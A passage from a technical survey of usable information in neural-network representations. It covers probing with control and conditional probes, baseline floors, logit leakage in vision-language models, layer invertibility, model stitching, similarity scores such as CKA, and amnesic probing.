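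The layer computed its output from the pair alone, so this rise violates the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues argue that a measure for machine learning should allow such rises. Their example is decryption, which adds no mutual information with a message's topic but makes the topic much easier to predict. A network's layers can likewise make later prediction easier, and exact mutual information does not measure this improvement.

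A restricted form of the inequality still holds. If the decoder family can already perform a computation, doing that computation first cannot raise usable information. For example, a linear layer cannot increase the information usable by a linear probe. A rise therefore shows that the layer computed something the family cannot, but not that training was responsible. A wide layer of random ReLU units would almost certainly make the XOR linearly predictable too.

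### What a probe's loss measures

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, split a probe's average loss into three terms. If p(T|R) is the true distribution of the property given the representation and q(T|R) is the probe's prediction, then

loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q),

where KL is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The label entropy H(T) is the same for every representation. A low loss can therefore mean that the representation is rich in information or that the probe has learned to predict the property well from it. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that Hewitt and Liang were right to distinguish these cases.

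For the XOR, the terms are 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit before the extra unit and 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 bits after it. Only the probe error changes. This holds whenever the representation determines the input, because I(T;R) is then fixed. Any difference between two layers, or between a trained and an untrained model, then comes from the term that Pimentel and colleagues treated as estimation error.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the control task with a control that randomises the representation instead of the labels. Assuming that the randomisation removes all information, they derived nearly identical errors for the two methods. But in Hewitt and Liang's control task, each word always gets the same random label, so a large probe can still memorise the labels. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.09 to 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz call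 this high agreement because the correlations between accuracy and loss under the same control were no higher than 0.18.

Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, divide the loss further, to separate what the input leaves uncertain from what the encoder loses. If C is a clean text, X a corrupted copy and Z the encoder's output, the loss of a readout that predicts C from Z is

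loss = H(C|X) + I(C;X|Z) + KL(p‖q).

The terms measure the ambiguity of the input, the information about C that the encoder discards, and the mismatch between the readout and the true distribution.

One experiment compared encoders of the same design trained with two different objectives. The first objective made the vectors for differently corrupted copies of a text agree. The second required a linear map to predict the clean text from the vectors. In a controlled test, the corruption was reversible and the experimenters supplied the correct length, so H(C|X) was zero. They matched each corrupted text to one of 40,000 clean texts by comparing vectors. The encoders trained on text prediction found the right match more than 99.9% of the time, and those trained on agreement less than 1%.

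This failure alone cannot show whether the encoder lost the information or the readout failed to extract it. For one of the agreement encoders, subtracting the average vector raised the success rate from 0.76% to 100% when the queries were clean texts, so the readout had missed information that was present. For corrupted texts the rate rose only to 1.58%, so the cause there remains unclear.

With naturally occurring errors, the two objectives gave 13.5% and 98.8%. A speech generator trained to read the vectors had a word error rate of 99% with the agreement encoder and 22% with the other. Effective rank, which measures how many directions the vectors are spread over, did not reveal this difference. It was 15.76 and 15.82 for the averaged vectors from the two encoders. Each encoder was trained only once, and the training recipes differed in several ways in the tests with natural errors, but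 the contrast is large.

### What a layer adds to a baseline

A word's identity nearly determines its part of speech, so much of what a probe extracts from any layer may be the word's identity. Researchers often correct for this by subtracting the score of a baseline, such as the model's word vectors before any context is added. This subtraction can hide information that the layer has and the baseline lacks. Suppose the target is a pair of independent fair bits (B1, B2) and the baseline is B1. A layer that contains only B2 scores 1 bit, the same as the baseline, so the difference is zero, as it would be for a layer that only copies B1.

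Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues introduced, distinguishes these two layers. They extended usable information to several observations:

I_V(R→Y|W) = H_V(Y|W) − H_V(Y|W,R).

Two probes are trained, one on the baseline together with the layer and the other on the baseline together with a vector of zeros. Their losses differ by 1 bit for the layer that contains B2 and by 0 bits for the copy of B1.

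The result still depends on the decoder family. If the baseline is B1, the layer is B1 XOR B2 and the target is B2, the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe that receives both the baseline and the layer extracts nothing, because B2 is the XOR of the probe's two inputs.

Hewitt and colleagues applied linear probes to ELMo, a language model with two contextual layers above its word vectors. The table gives their results in bits.

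| Property | Layer 1 minus baseline | Layer 2 minus baseline | Layer 1 given baseline | Layer 2 given baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, conditioning halves the drop between the layers. In the second layer, it is mainly the word's identity that is harder to extract, rather than the information that context adds. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, the subtracted score fell from 0.219 bits at layer 4 to 0.210 at layer 7, while the conditional score stayed at about 0.226.

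In theory, a conditional score cannot be lower than the corresponding difference, because the probe that receives both the baseline and the layer can always ignore the baseline. The first layer's sentiment scores break this rule by 0.01 bits, so rounding and training error of about that size affect the smallest contrasts in the table.

### Floors and ceilings

Conditional probing measures an addition to a baseline, but not how much there was to add. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points for a probe's R². The floor is the best R² that anyone could achieve from a restricted part O of the input, chosen to fit the question. The ceiling is the best R² from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is

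U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested the idea on small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. The best weight for each study depends on its sampling variance, which the model receives, and on how much the true effects differ between studies, which the model must infer. The probe predicted the logarithm of the total weight, and the floor used only the sampling variances.

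| Quantity | Training distribution | Noisier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The probe recovered a similar share of the available information on noisier studies, where the target was harder for any method to infer. The raw score and the gain from conditional probing, which fell from 0.58 to 0.31, make the representation look worse on these studies because they don't adjust for that difficulty.

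In exact arithmetic, an injective layer has the same ceiling as the input, so a probe falls short of it only because of the form of the information and the probe's own limits. The floor matters more in practice, because the text of a prompt often reveals the property a probe is meant to find. Garg computed floors for four well-known studies of language models, using short character and word sequences from the text or, for the board game Othello, a summary of the moves that doesn't simulate flipping discs.

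| Property | Floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places around the world (R²) | 0.61 | About 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |
| Othello board as black, white or empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, trained on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
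| User's age, gender, education and social status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

The last four rows give accuracies. The results for a world map and for a notion of truth that carries over between subjects are well above the floor, but those for a map of New York are not, because borough names and street numbers already reveal much of the location.

A score near the floor doesn't show that the model lacks the property. The conversations in the last row were written to reveal the user's attributes, so almost any method would succeed, whatever the model represents. The decoders used to set the floors also included nonlinear ones, which makes the floors hard for a linear probe to beat.

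The Othello rows are a real case of the XOR example. A linear probe can classify discs almost perfectly as "mine" or "theirs" from the perspective of the player about to move, but converting this to "black" or "white" takes an XOR with that player's colour. A nonlinear probe for black and white recovered 45% of the headroom, whereas the linear one scored below the floor.

### From hidden states to output scores

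Usable information can also be tracked through to a model's output, where the model reduces thousands of coordinates to a one-word answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether pictures contained a certain object. They then trained linear probes to predict details of each picture from the hidden states and from the logits, the scores for possible next tokens. They also used the tuned lens, a learned map that turns each layer's hidden state into provisional logits.

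The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Lower numbers are better in the last two columns.

| Probe's input | Accuracy for the object's colour | Average error in number of other objects | Squared error for added image noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Provisional logits for "yes" and "no" at all layers | 0.62 | 1.13 | 0.03 |
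| Final logits, top 2 | 0.14 | 1.78 | 0.78 |
| Final logits, as many as layers | 0.84 | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| Final logits, twice as many as layers | 0.85 | 1.27 | 0.05 |
| Final logits, only 20 visible per answer | 0.48 | 1.55 | 0.08 |
| No information | 0.12 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

If the eight colours are equally common, Fano's inequality implies that a decoder with an accuracy of 0.85 makes predictions that carry at least 1.97 of the 3 bits of information about colour. Fewer than a hundred logits therefore gave the decoder about as much information about colour as the best hidden state did. The number of other objects, which the question didn't mention, was harder to predict, but the logits still helped.

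The final logits are a linear function of the normalised last hidden state, so roughly as many logits as the state has coordinates would generally be enough to reconstruct it. Some leakage is therefore expected, but how few logits are enough to recover a particular property can't be determined from the architecture alone.

The question always named the object's shape, and often its colour or material, so a probe could predict these attributes without any information from the picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the attributes named in the question from the others. Probes predicted both kinds from the logits, and were more accurate on the named ones.

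The result matters for privacy because many commercial services reveal the top 20 logits. In that setting, probes did better than chance after training on 100 queries, and their accuracy levelled off after around 5,000 queries.

### Recovering the inputs of image-network layers

Researchers can also fit a decoder to reconstruct a layer's entire input instead of one property of it. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to one small patch of its input at a time. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct 40,000 patches from the layer's outputs, then measured R² on 8,000 further patches.

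Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, R² fell from about 1 in the first to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last in seven of the networks. Each decoder reconstructs the input of its own layer, so this drop isn't a cumulative loss of the image. Each decoder also receives the layer's output at only one location. Neighbouring outputs depend on overlapping patches, so the whole output may retain much more.

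Compression predicted how well a layer could be inverted more consistently than depth did. The researchers calculated a layer's compression ratio by counting the directions that account for 98% of the variation in its patches and dividing by the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet50 have identical dimensions, but their R² values were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and their compression ratios were 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, respectively. The layer whose inputs varied in the fewest directions was the easiest to invert.

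To separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, they replaced each layer's weights with random ones and repeated the test on the same patches. Averaged over layers, the trained weights gave a lower R² than the random weights in eight of the nine networks. Most of the differences were small, and the largest was −0.103, in AlexNet. The researchers consider differences smaller than about 0.01 in magnitude too sensitive to the choice of decoder to interpret. This rules out ResNet50, MobileNetV2, SqueezeNet and ResNet18, the one network where the trained weights gave a higher R² (by 0.006).

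These averages combine effects that offset each other. A weight matrix can be split into singular vectors, which are its input and output directions, and singular values, which are how strongly it scales along those directions. The researchers copied one trained property at a time into a random layer, in the nine networks and in four more trained on smaller images. Copying the singular vectors raised the average R² in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying the singular values lowered it in all 13, and so did matching how often each unit is active.

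Wider, nonlinear decoders kept recovering more wherever the layer had a real bottleneck, so the linear R² is only a lower bound. In 18 of 20 sampled layers, the difference between trained and random weights had the same sign with the widest decoder as with the linear one. The decoders failed both quality checks that the researchers had set in advance. The first required scores to level off as the decoder grew in at least 80% of tests, but they did so in only 63%. The second required a low enough score on shuffled targets in at least 90% of tests, and 58% met it.

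The study also compared R² with the exact information in cases simple enough to calculate it. For patches of nine black or white pixels and noisy encoders, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with the best possible decoder and 0.85 with a linear one. When an encoder trained on a task had measurably more or less information than a random one, ranking them by linear R² gave the correct order only 68% of the time.

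One reason is that R² gives more weight to directions in which the input varies a lot, while mutual information counts every direction that stands out from the noise. In a Gaussian model of one ResNet18 layer, the trained filters carried 206 bits and random filters carried 261. In two later layers at low noise, the trained filters carried less information than the random ones but gave a higher R².

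### Choosing the predictor family

The main objection to usable information is that the choice of the family V is arbitrary, and that a different choice can reverse a comparison. For example, the table gives the usable information, in bits, that the pair (B1, B2) and a noisy copy of the XOR each have about the XOR. The noisy copy is wrong 10% of the time.

| Predictor family | From the pair | From the noisy XOR |
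|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 | 0.53 |
| Linear threshold, with a free probability on each side | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1 | 0.53 |
| All functions | 1 | 0.53 |

The noisy copy is better for the first two families and worse for the others. Both of the first two could be called linear, but the pair has usable information for one and none for the other. A claim that one layer has more usable information than another is therefore incomplete without the decoder family.

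Training choices can change the family too. Many probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, which makes directions with little variance harder to read. Santoso and colleagues give an example with two independent features and a fixed penalty. Changing the features' variances from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.8 loses no information, but it raises the error in predicting the first feature from 0.13 to 0.21 and lowers the error for the second from 0.69 to 0.31. Without the penalty, a linear probe would predict both features perfectly in either case.

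One reply is to report results for several families, from constant predictions up to large networks. Hewitt and colleagues mention an approach of this kind in later work by Pimentel's group. If the same layer ranks first with every family, the choice of family doesn't affect the comparison. If the order changes, the family at which it changes indicates how the information is encoded. For the pair, the order changes at one hidden layer. With real data, larger probes also need more examples, and a drop in held-out performance among the largest probes means that they have overfitted, not that less information is available.

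Another reply, which Hewitt and colleagues give, is to treat the family of probes as a hypothesis. In their view, choosing linear probes means proposing that the model encodes the property linearly, and the probe's success or failure tests that proposal.

The family can also match whatever will read the representation. For privacy, that reader is an attacker with a certain amount of data and access, as in the test with 20 visible logits. For the model itself, it is the model's next computation. A transformer's attention heads normalise the hidden state and multiply it by a matrix, so a linear probe on the normalised state measures what one such step could extract. The feed-forward network in the same layer can compute an XOR, so the matching probe has one hidden layer of the same width and activation function. After the final layer, the model applies a linear map followed by a softmax, the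 same form as a linear classification probe.

Even when a probe has the same form as the model's next layer, its weights can be chosen freely, whereas the layer's weights are fixed. If the layer's weight matrix ignores a direction, it cannot pass on what that direction encodes, even if a linear probe can read it. Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues that reduces this mismatch by using the network's own weights to define the family of probes. Stitching goes further and uses the remaining layers of a second model as the readout. Causal tests change the activations and measure whether the model's output changes.

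## Comparing two learned representations

A known formula turns the residual stream into the KV cache, but no such formula turns one trained model's hidden states into another's, even when the two are training runs of the same model from different random initial weights. A researcher can still run both networks on the same inputs and ask whether either representation holds information that the other lacks.

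### Agreement on the input and on a task

Let Z1 and Z2 be two networks' activations for the same input X. Z1 contains everything that Z2 holds about X if

I(X;Z2|Z1) = 0,

so that someone who knows Z1 learns nothing more about X from Z2. For a task Y, such as predicting a class label, the condition is I(Y;Z2|Z1) = 0. Almudévar and Ortega, in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations "representationally similar" if the first condition holds in both directions, and "functionally similar" for Y if the second does. "Similar" here means exactly equivalent.

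In a deterministic network with discrete inputs, X determines Z2, so I(X;Z2|Z1) equals H(Z2|Z1) and the first condition is equivalent to the containment condition H(Z2|Z1) = 0. For noisy representations, the first condition is weaker than containment, because Z2 may include its own noise unrelated to X.

If two representations retain the same information about the whole input, they also retain the same information about every task label computed from it. If Y = f(X), the data processing inequality gives I(Y;Z2|Z1) ≤ I(X;Z2|Z1), so if the right side is zero, the left side is too. By the same argument, representations that retain the same information about the 100 classes of the image dataset CIFAR-100 also retain the same information about its 20 broader superclasses.

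Two representations can agree on a task and still retain different information about the input. Let X = (B1, B2, B3) consist of three independent fair bits, with Z1 = (B1, B2), Z2 = (B1, B3) and Y = B1. Both representations determine Y, but Z1 also retains B2 and Z2 also retains B3, so each has 1 bit about the input that the other lacks.

### Injective networks always agree

If Z1 is injective on the inputs that occur, it already identifies X, and

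I(X;Z2|Z1) ≤ H(X|Z1) = 0

whatever Z2 is. Two injective representations of the same discrete input therefore agree in both directions, on the input and on every task.

For almost all weights, the last hidden state of a language model identifies the prompt, so the representations of a trained model and an untrained one with random weights and a different size meet the exact criterion. Two representations can fail it only if at least one maps different inputs to the same activations or adds noise. To distinguish injective networks, a comparison has to limit how one representation may be converted into the other.

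### Stitching as usable conditional information

Model stitching imposes such a limit. The researcher runs an input through the first layers of network 1 to get Z1, then applies a map s that gives Z1 the shape of Z2. The researcher then feeds the result to the remaining layers of network 2, called its head, h2. Training changes only s. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reported that one affine map (a linear map plus a constant) could join convolutional networks trained from different initial weights, in many cases without a significant loss of performance.

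Almudévar and Ortega connect this procedure to usable information. Their predictor family V contains the head h2 and every stitched predictor that applies a permitted map s and then h2.

1. With only Z1 available, the best predictor in V is the best stitched one. Call its cross-entropy L(1→2).
2. With both Z1 and Z2 available, the predictor can take the stitched route or use h2 on Z2 as normal, with cross-entropy L(2). The best loss is the smaller of the two.
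3. The usable information about Y that Z2 adds to Z1 is the difference between these best losses:

I_V(Z2→Y|Z1) = L(1→2) − min(L(1→2), L(2)) = max(0, L(1→2) − L(2)).

The increase in loss from stitching is a usable version of the conditional mutual information, but a poorly trained stitching map makes this increase too large.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, provide numbers for this formula. They joined smaller and larger language models of the same family with affine maps and measured the loss in predicting the next token of web text. Pythia-160m has a loss of 3.14 nats on its own and 3.99 nats when its later layers receive converted hidden states from Pythia-70m. The gap is 3.99 − 3.14 = 0.85 nats, or 1.23 bits per token. The gap in the other direction is 4.21 − 3.60 = 0.61 nats, or 0.88 bits per token. The table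 gives all three pairs in nats.

| Models | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Gap | Smaller alone | Larger into smaller | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m and 160m | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.85 | 3.60 | 4.21 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.31 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.92 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 0.21 |

Chen and colleagues trained the maps to reproduce the other model's activations rather than to lower the prediction loss. Another affine map may give a lower loss, so these gaps are upper bounds.

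A comparison needs to test both directions. With the Gemma models, testing only the larger model's states in the smaller model would reveal a gap of 0.21 nats but miss the gap of 0.92 nats in the other direction. The simplest cause of such an asymmetry is that one representation holds more than the other's task head needs. If Y is the pair (B1, B2), a representation that holds both bits converts easily into one that holds only B1, but no map from B1 can bring the loss on the pair below 1 bit.

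Almudévar and Ortega often found asymmetry in image classifiers and attributed it to information lost in layers that cannot be inverted. But a layer with hundreds of ReLU units usually gives every image in a dataset a different activation, so the limited maps and fixed heads are a more likely cause.

Chen and colleagues also converted Pythia-70m's states into the larger model's space and back. This raised the smaller model's loss only from 3.60 to 3.62, so the first conversion had kept nearly everything that the smaller model's later layers use. But the loss was higher (3.99) when the larger model's later layers ran on the converted states, because those layers could not use the information well in that form.

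### A gap of zero does not prove containment

With an optimal head and unrestricted maps, a good enough map closes the stitching gap if Z2 adds no information about Y to Z1, that is, if I(Y;Z2|Z1) = 0. Almudévar and Ortega also state the converse, but it is false. A gap of zero shows only that Z1 predicts Y at least as well as Z2 does, H(Y|Z1) ≤ H(Y|Z2), and the two may still hold different information about Y.

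Suppose Y is a fair bit and Z1 and Z2 are copies of it, each wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. Replacing either copy with the other leaves the loss at 0.47 bits, so the gap is zero in both directions. With both copies, the loss falls to 0.26 bits, because the copies usually err on different inputs. Z2 therefore adds 0.21 bits of information about Y to what Z1 provides.

Stitching does not detect this because no predictor in its family takes both representations as input. Conditional probing, which uses both, would detect the 0.21 bits here even with linear probes.

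### Stitches between unrelated networks

Two networks can also agree on a task while responding to entirely different features of the input. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, took a network that recognises greyscale handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy and gave its later layers the activations of a network trained on plain coloured images, one colour per class. They trained and tested the stitch on the coloured images, which contain no digits, and accuracy was 100% at every layer they tried.

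They then replaced the first network with random vectors, one per class, with added noise. Stitched into the later blocks of an ImageNet classifier, these vectors gave 100% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the classifier on its own images. The activations in these tests form one cluster per class, and a simple map can send each cluster to a region that the head assigns to the right label. Z1 therefore determines Y, and I(Y;Z2|Z1) is zero, but this doesn't support any inference about the rest of the input.

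A stitch trained on the task can also exploit the second network's head. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, checked whether the layer most similar to a given layer was that layer itself. With stitches trained on the task loss, this held in 64% of cases for a small convolutional network and 24% for a small vision transformer. Balogh and Jelasity argue that these stitches produce activations that the head classifies well but that are unlike any the second network normally computes.

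Direct matching, which chooses the map that brings s(Z1) closest to Z2, passed this check every time. Ranking layers by matching error also identified the corresponding layer of a separately trained convolutional network in 92.5% of cases, compared with 35.3% for task-trained stitches. In the vision transformers, no method exceeded 35%.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, keep the stitch but change its training inputs. For each training image, they adjust random noise until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents the image. They train the stitch to reproduce the second network's response to this adjusted noise, then test it on normal images. If the second network responds to features that the first ignores, it represents the adjusted noise differently from the original image, and the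 stitch learns the wrong correspondence. When the first network relied on coloured pixels planted in the images, ordinary stitching showed high agreement in the deep layers, while this version fell to chance.

### Similarity scores as limits on the map

Instead of predicting a label, a map can try to reconstruct Z2 itself. Suppose the predictor is a Gaussian with fixed variance σ² and mean ψ(Z1), where ψ is a permitted map. If the family can also compute Z2 exactly from the input, the usable information that X adds about Z2 once Z1 is known is the smallest mean squared error divided by 2σ², in nats. Almudévar and Ortega turn this error into a score,

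S(1→2) = 1 − min E‖Z2 − ψ(Z1)‖² / Var(Z2),

which is the R² of the reconstruction, and take the lower of the two directions.

Common methods differ in which maps they allow. Linear regression allows any affine map, while Procrustes analysis allows only rotations and reflections, sometimes with one overall scale factor. As with any predictor family, allowing more maps cannot lower the score.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most widely used similarity scores, fits no map at all. If the matrices A and B hold the two networks' centred activations, with one row per input, linear CKA is

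‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating either representation or rescaling it as a whole leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others does not.

A small example shows how the result of the comparison depends on these limits. Let Z1 = (u, v), where u and v are independent standard Gaussian variables, and let Z2 be one of four functions of them. The table gives the lower of the values for the two directions under each set of maps.

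| Z2 | Rotation or reflection | With one scale factor | Linear CKA | Any affine map | Any function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (v, −u) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2u, 2v) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3u, v) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| (u³, v³) | −9 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |

A negative score means the best permitted map predicts worse than a constant. In every row, each representation determines the other, so all four pairs are equivalent under the exact criterion. A researcher who requires a score of 0.95 would judge the third pair different using CKA but the same using linear regression.

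The case in the third row can arise between two networks that compute the same function. In a network with two linear layers, multiplying the first weight matrix by any invertible matrix Q and the second by Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that such networks can solve a task with almost arbitrary hidden representations, and built one whose activations trace the outline of an elephant. Requiring the network to withstand noise in its weights removes most of this freedom.

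*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) interprets CKA in terms of decoders. If we assign random, uncorrelated target values to the inputs and fit a linear readout to each representation, with a penalty on large weights, then linear CKA is the average agreement between the two readouts' predictions, suitably normalised. The weight penalty favours directions with high variance, which is why stretching u lowers the score in the third row. Penalising the size of the readout's output instead gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis, and this score is 1 in that row.

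### How closely the scores agree in practice

Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers of 14 designs. For the fully connected networks, they tested how well the reconstruction score that allows rotation and one scale factor predicted three standard measures. R² was 0.937 for CKA and 0.912 for representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between inputs in the two representations. It was 0.650 for SVCCA, which discards low-variance directions before looking for correlations. They treat the standard measures as proxies for usable information because these measures correlate with the reconstruction score but are not equivalent to it.

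Affine maps scored highest and pure rotations lowest for every pair of layers. This ordering must hold if the fitting works, so it tests the optimisation, not the networks. As the reconstruction score approached 1, the probability that a stitched network kept more than 95% of its normal accuracy also approached 1. Many pairs with low reconstruction scores also stitched well, which would be expected if the networks share the information needed for the task and differ elsewhere.

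On CIFAR-100, stitched networks kept a larger share of their accuracy on the 20 superclasses than on the 100 classes, with rare exceptions. The exact theorem about coarser tasks does not guarantee this for limited maps, because two predictors can have the same loss on the 100 classes while one mostly confuses classes within a superclass and the other confuses classes from different superclasses. The experiments included no transformers or language models, so how far these relationships hold for them is unknown.

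### What to report with a comparison

A claim that two models have "the same" representation needs enough detail to show what would have counted as different. For a stitch, that means reporting the inputs, the task, the permitted maps, the training objective, and four losses, one for each model alone and one for each stitched direction. Results for a weaker and a stronger set of maps show whether the conclusion depends on which maps are permitted. If rotations fail and affine maps succeed, the representations differ by a linear change of coordinates. If only a deep network can convert one into the other, that network may itself be performing much of the computation the task requires.

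An untrained network is also a useful control here. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much the stitch learns on its own.

Unrelated data can produce similarity scores far from zero, so scores also need to be compared with a baseline. For two unrelated sets of 4,096 independent features with equal variance, measured on 1,000 inputs, linear CKA averages about 0.8. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) point out that this baseline rises with the width of the networks, and that reporting the best match among many pairs of layers inflates the score further. To correct for both effects, they shuffle how inputs are paired between the two networks, repeat the whole search over layers, and set the corrected score's zero at a high percentile of the shuffled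 results. The Pythia comparison also involved such a search, because Chen and colleagues chose the larger model's layer by its SVCCA score.

A prominent claim is that vision and language models develop increasingly similar representations as they grow. After the correction, this trend largely disappeared in CKA, but larger models still agreed more on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) then required shared neighbours to be at similar distances as well. The stricter this requirement was, the flatter the trend became. The same pattern appeared in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, so a change from local to global structure does not explain the flattening.

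## Testing whether the model uses what its activations retain

A layer's entropies and probe scores depend only on the inputs and the layer's activations, so they don't show whether the rest of the network uses what the layer retains. Suppose a layer holds two independent fair bits, Z = (B1, B2), and the rest of the network outputs B1. The layer determines the input, so H(X|Z) = 0, but changing B2 never changes the output. If we replace the later layers with ones that output B2, the network uses the other bit, but every entropy and probe score for this layer stays the same.

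To find out which bit the network uses, a researcher has to change one without the other and run the later layers. Measuring how well each bit predicts the output is not enough, because if B2 always equals B1 in the data, B2 predicts the output perfectly even though the network does not use it.

A probe can also succeed by inferring a property from other information in the activations. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for signs that language models represent the routes they do not choose in a symbolic world. In one experiment, a decoder could identify the target route by elimination if it knew only the chosen route. Sion then built pairs of worlds in which elimination could do no better than chance (50%), and the decoder scored 52.1%.

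### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words, to test whether the model used that property.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the directions that the classifier ignores, so that it can no longer predict anything.
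3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until a classifier does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).
4. Pass the altered activations to the model's word-prediction layer.

Any large change to the activations can harm the model, so for comparison they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracies in percent for the last layer. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

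| Property | Probe | Commonest label | Words, property removed | Words, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

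A linear probe could detect phrase boundaries from the activations, but removing this information did not make word prediction worse. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from removal (absolute value about 0.09), although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

The result for grammatical relations is much less clear. INLP removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to above 92% for every other property but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed more than information about grammatical relations.

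Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests with INLP and with two methods that distort the activations less, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which runs from the average activation for that label to the average for all the others. LEACE removes all linearly available information about the property. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in percent, with the result of removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

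| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses them. With the gentler methods, targeted removal did more damage than random removal in every case, but the effects were much smaller. Removing grammatical relations reduced performance by 85 percentage points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. The evidence that BERT uses these properties is therefore stronger than any estimate of how much it relies on them.

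All three methods remove only what a linear classifier can find. For example, they would leave the XOR of two separately stored bits untouched, and a later layer could still compute it. Elazar and colleagues saw signs that later layers recover what was removed. After they removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. If the output doesn't change after a property is removed from a middle layer, later layers may therefore have rebuilt that property.

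Removing a property from the activations can also remove information correlated with it. For example, a word's position in a sentence is related to its grammatical role, so a classifier trained to find the role may rely partly on position.

### Replacing part of a state

Replacing a model's entire state with its state from another prompt must reproduce that prompt's output, as in the test that gave "Canberra" at every layer. Replacing only part of the state can show which part the output depends on.

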